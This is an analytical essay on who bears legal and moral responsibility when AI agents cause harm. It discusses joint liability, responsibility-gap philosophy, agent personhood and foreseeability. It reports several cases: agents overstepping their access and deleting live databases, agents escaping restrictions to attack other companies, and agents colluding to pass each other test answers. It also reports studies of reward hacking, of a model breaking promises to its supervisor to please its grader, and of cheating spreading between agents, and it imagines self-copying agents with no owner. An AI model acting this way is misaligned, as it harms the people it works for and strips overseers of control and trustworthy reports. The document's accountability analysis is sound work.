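The standard objection to dividing duties is that it lets everyone blame someone else. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the political theorist Dennis Thompson's phrase "many hands" to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing several of them. Programming errors, the machine's design, poor testing and the handling of early complaints all contributed. When many people contribute to a harm, the person closest to it may not have made the decision that mattered, and there may be no single decision that looks bad enough to explain it.

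Shavit and colleagues give a milder example of the same difficulty. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive, non-refundable plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the power to buy things, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each can blame the other three, much as PocketOS and its suppliers blamed one another in public.

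Joint and several liability is an old legal answer to this problem. An injured person can collect the full amount from any party that is legally liable for the harm, and that party can then recover the others' shares from them. The companies still argue about who did what, but with each other and after the victim has been paid. The EU's data protection law already combines this rule with separate roles, giving different duties to the company that decides how personal data will be used and the company that processes it. Either company may have to compensate the victim in full if it is responsible for any part of the harm, and it can then recover the other's share. The Product Liability Directive also makes companies jointly liable when more than one is liable for the same damage.

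The rule can be harsh on a company that was 5 percent at fault, which may have to pay everything because the others are bankrupt. It also gives claimants a reason to pursue the richest company instead of the most careless one. Many American states have limited the rule for these reasons. Since 1986, California has kept it for financial losses but made each defendant pay only its own share for pain and suffering. But when one company can't pay, someone has to bear the loss, and a company that was partly at fault has a weaker claim to be spared than a customer who did nothing wrong.

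Joint liability applies only to parties who are already liable. If a model developer legally owes nothing to a stranger, adding other defendants won't change that.

### Setting shares for PocketOS

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* recommends basing each party's share of responsibility on how risky its conduct was, including what it knew about the risk, and how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm. The percentages below illustrate one judgment based on the public facts and assume that all four companies were legally liable.

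| Company | What it could have done | In its favour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Kept the token away from the agent and a recent backup elsewhere | It wrote safety rules, and the token's reach was unclear | 40% |
| Railway | Delayed the deletion and made the token's reach clear | It warned about the backups and recovered the data | 30% |
| Cursor | Made its advertised guardrails stop the command | It neither created nor stored the token | 15% |
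| Anthropic | Trained the model to check before an irreversible step | It could not see how PocketOS had arranged its data | 15% |

PocketOS has the largest share because it controlled both the token and the backups. Railway's share is nearly as large because it already delayed deletions made through its dashboard, so it knew that a delay was useful and feasible. That delay existed before the accident, so it isn't the kind of later repair that American courts generally don't let claimants use to prove carelessness. If Crane is right that no available token could have been limited to managing domains, perhaps ten points should move from PocketOS to Railway.

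Anthropic's share of the responsibility is the hardest to set. The model did what the constitution warns against, but Shavit and colleagues point out that a developer can't guarantee how a model will behave, and one lapse is weak evidence about whether the training was careless. Data on how often the model deletes things on a guess, compared with rival models, could justify a much larger share or none.

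Suppose the rental firms could prove losses of $100,000. Under joint liability, they could collect all of it from PocketOS, which could then claim $30,000 from Railway and $15,000 each from Cursor and Anthropic. If Cursor could not pay, a court might divide its $15,000 among the others in proportion to their shares. PocketOS would then pay about $47,100, Railway $35,300 and Anthropic $17,600. If each company were liable only for its own share, the rental firms would not recover Cursor's $15,000.

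Under current American law, this arrangement would probably help the rental firms much less, because they have no contract with PocketOS's suppliers. PocketOS would have to recover what it could under its own contracts, and software suppliers commonly cap their liability. Dividing responsibility by role would work for people in the rental firms' position only if legislators let third parties enforce the duties and, as in Warner's bill, made those duties impossible to waive.

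Such a law would leave the rental firms unpaid if all four companies did everything their roles required and the agent still deleted the data. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or company should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. To achieve that, the law would also have to name someone to pay when nobody was at fault.

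## The view that nobody can fairly be blamed, and the replies

A law can require someone to pay for harm that was nobody's fault, but it can't make that person deserve blame. Some philosophers argue that AI will cause more and more harms for which nobody does. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gave the problem its name, and the argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
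2. A learning machine acts on rules that its makers did not write, and it may go on changing them while in use.
3. Neither its makers nor its operators can therefore predict or control everything it does.
4. For some of the harm it causes, nobody meets the conditions in step 1, so blaming anyone would be unjust.

Andreas Matthias begins with a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the loss. Matthias then imagines a vehicle that steers itself and learns from its own video which terrain is easy to cross. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the operator cannot be accused of giving a bad command. The programmer can say the algorithm was sound and the decision depended on what the vehicle had learned on Mars.

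Another of his examples is a lift system that learns a building's traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but that doesn't guarantee a short wait for this executive. Such a system has to make some errors in order to learn, so Matthias doesn't regard them as flaws that somebody should have removed. He also thinks society cannot do without such machines.

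In a footnote, Matthias rejects the reply that makers can predict errors statistically, because a statistic is no guarantee. This is the weakest part of his argument. People are often blamed for risks they could predict only statistically. A manufacturer that knows one in 10,000 of its brakes will fail can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which car would crash. Similarly, if an agent does something destructive in one run out of 10,000, a company that starts 50 runs a day has about a 63 percent chance of at least one destructive run within 200 days.

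### Sparrow's process of elimination

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) reaches a similar conclusion by ruling out the candidates for blame. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft makes no targeting error and has a reason, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

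Sparrow argues that the programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, because the army then accepted the risk. He adds that a sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target, and remains responsible if they do. Sparrow concedes that existing autonomous weapons are enough like artillery for the same reasoning to apply. But he thinks holding the officer responsible becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine what it does.

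The only remaining candidate for blame is the machine. Sparrow argues that we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer, which no foreseeable machine will have. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but are too young to be fully responsible. The comparison undermines his case for excusing the officer. Recruiting children under 15 to fight is a war crime, and people blame the adult who hands a child a rifle even though nobody can predict whom the child will shoot. Likewise, if deploying an autonomous weapon is wrong, whoever deploys it has done something wrong.

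### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several problems. They call it the culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame for a harm. They don't think learning machines created this gap, since large bureaucracies already had the problem of many hands.

A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their actions to one another, for example when a doctor can't tell a patient why an AI system produced a diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, officials can't explain their decisions to citizens. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite American states whose private contractors couldn't or wouldn't explain errors in the software that allocated welfare benefits.

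The active responsibility gap exists before anything goes wrong. People who build or use AI may not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or they may lack the skill or motivation to do it. One example is a technology manager who believes that protecting users' privacy is somebody else's concern.

People can easily mistake an active responsibility gap for a culpability gap. Suppose nobody at the mail-order company checked what the agent's password gave it access to, because the programmer thought the IT department had checked and the IT department thought the programmer had. Afterwards, each can truthfully say they didn't know the agent could reach live orders, but that is a poor excuse because they didn't know only because neither made a check that one of them should have made.

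To close the gaps, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing organisations and technology together for "meaningful human control". The system must respond to the reasons of the relevant people, such as those who design, regulate and use it. For each of its important actions, at least one person must also understand what the system can and cannot do, and know that they may have to answer for that action.

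PocketOS did not meet the second requirement. Railway knew what the token allowed, PocketOS knew where it had stored the token, and Anthropic was best placed to know how often its model acted on a guess. Nothing suggests that any one person knew all three facts. This made the deletion harder for any of them to predict, but it doesn't show that they were all blameless, because PocketOS could have asked Railway about the token.

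### Blame for granting the access

Matthias's argument applies only partly to an agent with a vague goal and wide access. The developers of a language model did not write the rules it follows, so step 2 is half right. But the trained model usually stays the same while customers use it, even if an agent built on it keeps notes or edits its own instructions. So the developer can test the same model thousands of times before release, whereas nobody could have tested what the vehicle would learn on Mars.

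Step 3 is more doubtful, because a person grants the machine its permissions rather than the machine learning them. An agent without the password to the live orders can't use it to delete them, whatever it learned in training. Even an operator who can't predict a particular deletion may have complete control over whether the agent receives the password.

Blame for a harm often rests on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be physically unable to brake in time, but he chose to drink before driving. Matthias allows something like this in another footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is often the main one for AI agents, because the decision to grant access may be the last one a person makes before the harm.

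Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a trained commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. They say the same of a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour.

But the earlier choice must itself be a fault. An operator who gives an agent the administrator's password to save ten minutes has been careless, but one who relies on a vendor's false statement that a password opens only test data probably has not, and most of the blame then falls on the vendor.

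Suppose a company needs an agent to pay invoices. It limits each payment to $5,000, requires a person to approve new suppliers, and reviews the accounts every week. The agent misreads a reference number and pays a $4,000 invoice twice, and the supplier goes bankrupt before returning the money. If the developer also tested the model well, it is hard to find anyone who did wrong. This is a real culpability gap, but the payment limit kept the loss small.

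Nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone, so a vague goal alone does not make an operator blameworthy. But an operator is often blameworthy for combining a vague goal with access that turns an omission in the instructions into a disaster. Operators can also fairly be blamed if they keep a goal vague so that they can profit from methods they would be embarrassed to request, because they chose not to know what the agent would do.

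Luck complicates this account. Two companies may be equally careless with their passwords, but an agent deletes data at only one of them. If blame depends only on carelessness, both companies deserve the same amount, which may seem far too little to customers who have lost all their data.

Cases where agents break out of their permissions need separate treatment. OpenAI cannot be blamed for giving its agents access to Hugging Face, because it did not, but it can be blamed for resuming the tests in July despite earlier signs that agents were getting past their restrictions.

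### Do the gaps exist?

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer defined a responsibility gap in *Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (2017). A gap exists when it seems fitting to hold somebody accountable to a certain degree, but either there is no suitable person or the suitable people are accountable to a lesser degree. The unlucky company fits the second case, because its carelessness was minor compared with its customers' losses.

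Köhler and his colleagues doubt that technology creates new gaps of either kind, and think everyday ideas about accountability can handle these cases. In their view, anyone who took an unreasonable risk is accountable for it, and if nobody did, the harm was an accident and the feeling that someone must be to blame is mistaken. This argument is persuasive for the duplicate payment, because people accept that careful bookkeepers sometimes make the same mistake.

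Johannes Himmelreich challenges Sparrow's claim that commanders lack control. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), he argues that they can be responsible for harm because they are in command, even though they don't make every decision themselves. An operator who can start, restrict and stop an agent has similar control. The argument applies less well to developers, who don't command the agents their customers run.

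In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that no such gap exists, because responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technology. He rejects both the pessimists, who would halt or cut back AI, and the optimists, who want to bridge the gap. He distinguishes several forms of responsibility. An action may reflect somebody's character, somebody may owe an explanation for it, or somebody may have to face sanctions.

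The mail-order company's customers can demand that it explain the deletion and change how it uses agents, even if the deletion doesn't reflect badly on anyone's character. Tigard is right that these demands still make sense when blame doesn't. But this doesn't refute Matthias's narrower claim that nobody deserves blame for some harms.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that such gaps exist but don't find them troubling, according to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even after engineers have taken every reasonable precaution. Simpson and Müller would likewise accept autonomous weapons if the weapons reduced both the overall risk and the risk to each person involved, and if failures were as rare as technology allowed.

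Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has settled what reasonable precautions for AI are, whereas engineers have long-established standards for bridges. They also worry about letting technical experts decide what failure rate is acceptable. Courts used to rely heavily on doctors' opinions of what counted as good medical practice, but have become more willing to find those opinions unreasonable.

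### Taking responsibility, and leaving a gap open

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that if nobody is already responsible for autonomous weapons, a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to accept responsibility, even without being able to control or foresee what the weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility.

In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Maximilian Kiener objects to having a commander accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. He thinks people can instead make themselves answerable, which means owing the victims an explanation and a response. They can do this by declaring it, just as a person gives permission by saying yes, either before or after the harm occurs.

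The chief executive of Replit did something similar when he called his company's deletion of a customer's data unacceptable and promised changes. Air Canada, by contrast, denied responsibility for its chatbot's advice. Kiener's proposal therefore depends on somebody being willing to accept responsibility, and the companies with the most to lose may refuse. A deployer could withhold live passwords until someone agreed to answer for what the agent did with them. Junior staff would need safeguards, or they could end up in Elish's moral crumple zone.

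John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are worth having. In a tragic choice, such as a hospital's decision about which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed, every option sacrifices something important. People who make these choices may carry the guilt for years. Delegating such choices to a machine could spare people that guilt, but only if society doesn't then insist on finding a human to blame.

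This argument is reasonable for the hospital bed, but it doesn't extend to the coding-agent incidents, because the choice between deleting a database and leaving it alone wasn't tragic. It also doesn't justify leaving victims without compensation. Matthias himself points out that society can spread the cost of blameless accidents through insurance and taxes.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that compensation doesn't solve the whole problem. A rich company may treat damages as a business expense, and a court can't order payment for a reckless practice that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Public criticism can sometimes do more to change that company's behaviour, so it matters whether the criticism is deserved.

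### Agents with no traceable owner

California knew whom to sue over the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI owned the agents. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, P.A. Lopez (2026), who runs the AI Rights Institute, asks what would happen if nobody owned the agent. Lopez imagines an agent called Lucy that has web access, an email account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Lucy creates a new wallet that only it controls, copies itself to a rented server and keeps running on its own. Lopez says nobody has yet documented such an agent, but existing technology would allow one.

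*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running after its owner dies. It might do useful work, such as settling disputes between other AI systems, and become harmful only when circumstances change. Other owners might use anonymous companies to hide their identities.

These cases differ from Matthias's gap. An owner who is hiding may well deserve blame, but nobody can find them. Whoever gave Lucy a wallet and unrestricted internet access may have been careless. The dead owner may have been careless too, by launching an agent with no end date and no successor to supervise it. Better records would help more in these cases than a new theory of blame.

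One attempt to create those records is the Agent Name Service, a project the Linux Foundation started in November 2026 to help trace an agent to the person who launched it, Lopez reports. AI Frontiers argues for agent IDs on the grounds that people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse. An ID system might have helped Hugging Face identify its attackers sooner, but it would be less useful against criminals who deliberately run unregistered agents.

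An agent can also make responsibility harder to trace by hiring people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a case in which a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent pursues it by committing a crime. The agent divides the work among people it hires online, none of whom knows enough to realize they are helping to commit a crime. Agents can already hire people this way. In February 2026, a listing on the website RentAHuman offered payment for bringing a cold Pepsi to a man at a club in Barcelona.

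Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and the user and the hired workers in this story may all lack one. Joshua Krook would make users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would also extend developers' liability. He considers holding the agent itself responsible but finds the idea unsatisfying in practice.

### Making the agent answerable

AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, and the law attributes their actions to their owners, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* (2026). Several proposals would change this without claiming that agents are conscious or deserve blame.

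*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can grant separately, so an agent could be sued without having the right to vote. The paper's model is maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owners are far away or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can seize the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or cancel its registration.

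An agent might escape responsibility by copying itself and registering the copy under a new name, as a dishonest company dissolves to avoid its debts and then reopens. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* therefore suggests giving agents lasting identities, having them put up money that they forfeit if they misbehave, and recording which agent created which. The companies that provide the underlying models would refuse to serve unregistered agents. This would not stop an agent running on a downloaded open-weight model, which needs no company's permission.

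*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with the difficulty of identifying which AI did something. In its example, a homeowner asks an assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and enlists agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the companies accepts that its agent made the decision.

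Arbel and colleagues say the law needs to connect every action to a human, which they call thin identity. It also needs to pick out lasting agents with stable goals, which they call thick identity, so that a penalty affects the agent that misbehaved. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its actions would carry a digital certificate.

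Arbel and colleagues expect the AI systems running an A-corp to protect its assets, because AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal. The systems would share control only with other systems that had the same goals, and would avoid harming people because paying damages would reduce their resources. A-corps that failed to protect their assets would eventually run out of money.

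Financial penalties might work on agents that run for years and manage their own budgets. They would do little to deter an agent like the one at PocketOS, which owned nothing and had no future income that a court could threaten to take. The agents that attacked Hugging Face risked their own tasks to gather information for others, so they may not have responded to penalties as a profit-seeking company would.

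### Would this shield the people behind the agent?

The main objection is that people could use a legally separate agent to avoid paying for harm they caused. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised this objection in 2017, in *Of, For, and By the People*, when the European Parliament was considering a special legal status for robots. A company could put a risky agent into a separate legal entity, give the entity very little money and collect the profits. If the entity had $100,000 and caused $1 million of damage, the victims would recover at most a tenth of their losses from it.

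*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* cites a Roman precedent that illustrates the danger. Slave owners could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and were liable only up to its value. The paper's modern version would require agents to have registered capital or insurance. The protection for victims would depend on how much capital or insurance the law required.

The paper's main answer is that owners can already avoid liability by arguing that they didn't control or foresee what their agent did. In the individual registration system it describes, authorities would also pursue the operator whenever they could find one. Legal standing for agents is therefore a reasonable last resort when there is no owner to find. The case for it is weaker when there is one, because lawmakers could make the owner strictly liable without giving the agent legal standing.

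Arbel and colleagues answer the objection partly by requiring every A-corp to have identifiable human owners, who could be held responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Careful owners might still avoid liability, and victims could then recover only what the A-corp had. Under strict liability, victims could also claim against the owners.

LawAI avoids much of the problem by proposing that agents have legal duties but no legal rights. If an agent had a duty not to delete other people's data, a court could find that the agent had broken that duty and hold its operator vicariously liable, as it would hold an employer liable for an employee. The victims would claim against the operator directly, with no separate fund to limit what they could recover.

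## Could the harm have been foreseen, and by whom?

People who disagree about responsibility often disagree about what somebody could have known beforehand. If OpenAI could have foreseen an attack like the one on Hugging Face, it was careless to resume its tests, which supports both blame and a negligence claim. If nobody could have foreseen it, Matthias's knowledge condition excuses everyone, and the victim needs a rule such as strict liability. According to the news agency AFP, the law professor Matthew Tokson said after the attack that some people want AI companies to be strictly liable when an agent breaks out, while others would first ask whether the harm "couldn't possibly have been foreseen".

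Foresight alone doesn't prove negligence, because a company may know about a risk that no reasonable precaution would remove. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for such cases.

### The kind of harm and its exact course

American courts don't usually require a defendant to have foreseen exactly what happened. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a standard jury instruction with notes on case law, quotes a ruling that only "the general character of the event or harm" has to be foreseeable. The mail-order company's programmer did not need to predict that the agent would mistake paid orders for test records. It would be enough if it was foreseeable that an agent with the password to live orders might damage them.

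Often something else happens between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, which lawyers call an intervening cause. If it is extraordinary enough, it becomes a superseding cause and frees the defendant from liability. When the intervening cause is another party's misconduct, the California instruction requires the defendant to prove four things:

- the misconduct came after the defendant's own conduct
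- a reasonable person would consider it highly unusual
- the defendant did not know of it and had no reason to expect it
- it led to a different kind of harm from the kind the defendant's own conduct might have caused

If the AI company had carelessly trained a model that deletes things on a guess, its defence that the programmer handed over the wrong password would probably fail. Programmers often grant too much access, and lost data is the harm to expect from such a model.

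California has a separate jury instruction for crimes and other intentional wrongs, but a crime can also be foreseeable. Security researchers have warned about prompt injection for years, so a company whose agent reads web pages and holds private data could hardly call such an attack extraordinary.

A defendant might also argue that the agent itself was the superseding cause. The jury instruction refers to a third party, and software is not a legal person, but one of the rulings quoted with the instruction mentions an "other force". The argument is still weak in most cases, because the defendant gave the agent its goal and access.

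Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. In 2026, "an agent damaged data it could reach" was much easier to foresee than "seven hundred agents worked together to break into another company", though both descriptions may be accurate. California courts leave foreseeability to the jury unless the facts allow only one reasonable answer, so lawyers on each side will argue for the description that helps their case.

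### California's AB 316

Since January 1, 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They may still present any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that somebody else was at fault (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

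The mail-order company could therefore still argue that the orders had disappeared before the agent ran, that nobody could have expected the deletion, or that a vendor had wrongly said the password gave access only to test data. It could not argue that, because the agent made its own decision, the company was not responsible.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which the barred defence had succeeded. It gave the example of Air Canada's argument about its chatbot, which failed without any such law. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to foreseeability. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it still allows.

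The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It does not make anyone strictly liable, and the plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case. It may also be hard to apply. A judge would have to let the company argue that it could not have expected what happened, but not that the model caused the harm and the company did not. Evidence that a model behaves unpredictably could support both arguments.

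### Evidence that the kind of harm was foreseeable

The general danger has been public knowledge for more than sixty years. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that it should have stopped. He warned that people who can't interfere with a fast machine once it has started need to check beforehand that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". That warning applies to both the incomplete goal and the nine-second deletion.

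But Wiener also thought people would often fail to predict what a machine would do. He observed that the tactics of programs that learned to play checkers "may be quite unforeseen", and that people might not understand a machine's methods until long after it had finished its task. His article therefore supports the view that people could foresee the kind of harm but not its exact course.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples that are closer to the recent incidents. In digital evolution, a computer makes varied copies of candidate programs and keeps those that score best. Researchers in the field submitted 90 stories of surprising results, and the organisers chose 32.

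In one experiment, a system for repairing software had to fix a faulty sorting program. It made the program return an empty list, which the tests counted as correctly sorted. In another, programs were scored on how closely their output matched the correct answers, which were stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring software then gave perfect marks to that program and its rivals. Lehman and colleagues think a gap between what researchers measured and what they wanted is probably the most common source of surprise in digital evolution, partly because exploiting a loophole is often easier than doing the task.

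These stories show that by 2018 a program that destroyed files to raise its score was a known kind of failure. They also show that experts repeatedly failed to predict the particular loophole, even in systems far simpler than a language model. The organisers picked the stories for being surprising, so we can't tell from them how often such failures happen.

### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

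During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a language model's work. The model may learn to do what its users want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what users want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour alone which of these it has learned.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

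They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. The team also tested conflicts between the grader's preferences and those of users, OpenAI's leadership or fictional European laws, all on trivial matters of coding style such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model followed the grader more as training went on. Its choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little over training, so it had not simply become more suggestible.

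These results come from one training run of an older model that lacked the safety training a released model receives, and most of the tasks were short. They still suggest that a developer can measure this tendency during training. An OpenAI researcher did most of the training for the study, so somebody at the company knew about the results before they appeared in July 2026.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

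A test of one agent may reveal little about what a group will do. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test.

Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a file of everyone's earlier work, 94 percent cheated once they could see that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

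This resembles the Hugging Face attack, in which one agent justified continuing partly on the grounds that its peers were doing so. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems. Writing code to pass a faulty test is also much less serious than breaking into a company. The cheating did not always last, either, since all the agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

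One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This would make it harder for a developer whose model cheats in groups to argue that all models do.

### Evidence that particular acts were not foreseeable

OpenAI did not know about the software flaws that its agents used to reach the internet and could not have listed them beforehand, so it has a good defense against the charge that it should have fixed them. But that defense is weak against the charge that it should have expected the agents to find some flaw, because OpenAI was running the test to measure how well they could exploit flaws.

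Developers have a better excuse when a behaviour first appears in a more capable model. Anyone who had tested only the early version of o3 would have seen a modest difference of 16 points and might reasonably have expected a similar difference in the later version. Tests can also mislead because a system may behave differently in them. In one of Lehman and colleagues' stories, a researcher tested digital organisms and removed those that reproduced too quickly. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing until it was over.

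Very rare behaviour is hard to find even when tests are realistic. Anthropic's models compromised real systems in six test runs, about one in every 23,500. At that rate, if the runs were independent, a check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including at least one.

An agent can cause many accidents even after a test finds none. Suppose a developer runs an agent 10,000 times and sees no harmful deletions. By a standard statistical rule, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about three in 10,000. If customers then run the agent ten million times a year, a rate just under that limit would mean about 3,000 harmful deletions a year. The developer could not have foreseen any particular deletion, but it had no grounds for ruling such deletions out.

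### What the developer could have known

Developers have published some of the most specific warnings about their own models. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that the model sometimes took risky actions in coding work without asking. During internal use, it had found and used access tokens that nobody had given it for the task. PocketOS's agent ran on the same model and did much the same thing in April. Anthropic already knew about this kind of behaviour, though it could not have known about PocketOS's token.

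OpenAI had even more reason to expect trouble. Its staff had seen agents get past their restrictions in May and June, before it resumed the tests in July. Højmark and colleagues report that in June METR, an outside group, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a different, unreleased model, so METR's result was a weaker warning than what OpenAI's own staff had seen.

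In a similar case noted by Porcaro, a model being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to break into the institute's own systems to find the answers to an impossible task. The institute published this only after the attack, so OpenAI could not have used it as a warning, but it suggests that the behaviour was not limited to OpenAI's set-up.

### What deployers and operators could have known

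A deployer can't learn from a developer's reports about incidents the developer leaves out. *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in May, OpenAI's agents had already taken over the coding platform RubyGems and a wiki in Germany to pass each other answers to tests. OpenAI disclosed neither incident until outside researchers had found it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had made only 27 public. If that is right, a careful company deciding whether to use OpenAI's agents could have learned of only about a third of them.

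Deployers had better information about deletions. Replit's agent had wiped a customer's live records nine months before the PocketOS incident, and the case was widely known among people who build software. PocketOS also had Railway's warning about backups. PocketOS could have foreseen that an agent might delete live data, even though it did not know that this agent had a token that would allow the deletion.

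Cursor was better placed than PocketOS to foresee the danger. It sold a coding agent to many customers, had acknowledged a bug in a mode meant to restrict that agent, and had a commercial reason to study reports on the models it used.

An ordinary operator knows much less. AI products commonly carry a notice that the system can make mistakes, from which a reader can learn to check its answers but gets little idea of what an agent might do with a password. The person who asked an assistant to book gym classes had no obvious reason to expect it to remove another customer from a waiting list. Few such people would read a developer's long technical report, and a court would probably not expect them to.

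Even a careful operator might not notice that an instruction is dangerous. In Vaid's experiment, some agents' instructions included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. The sentence looks like a harmless description of the procedure, but agents cheated far more often when it was included. Among agents with no teammate's work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated with the sentence and 4 of 68 without it.

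A warning is relevant only if it came before the harm, which rules out some of the best evidence.

| Warning | Published | Before the PocketOS deletion? | Before the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener on incomplete purposes | 1960 | Yes | Yes |
| Lehman and colleagues on evolved loopholes | 2018 | Yes | Yes |
| News of the Replit deletion | July 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
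| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | No | Yes |
| Højmark and colleagues on reward-seeking | July 2026 | No | Unclear, though OpenAI staff took part |
| Vaid on cheating in groups | November 2026 | No | No |

Future defendants will find it harder to claim that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. The law professor Ryan Calo told reporters that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent, but that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". The same applies to operators. The hobbyist whose agent emptied a live database in July 2026 had less excuse than PocketOS had in April, because the PocketOS deletion had already been in the news.

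### What evidence would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be documents written before the harm. In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant records, including alerts, test results and messages between staff. California needs the date and a description of each of the 80 or more incidents, because any that happened after the July attack would not be evidence that it was foreseeable. An agent that reached an outside company's systems in June would be strong evidence, while one that only used too much computing power would be weak evidence.

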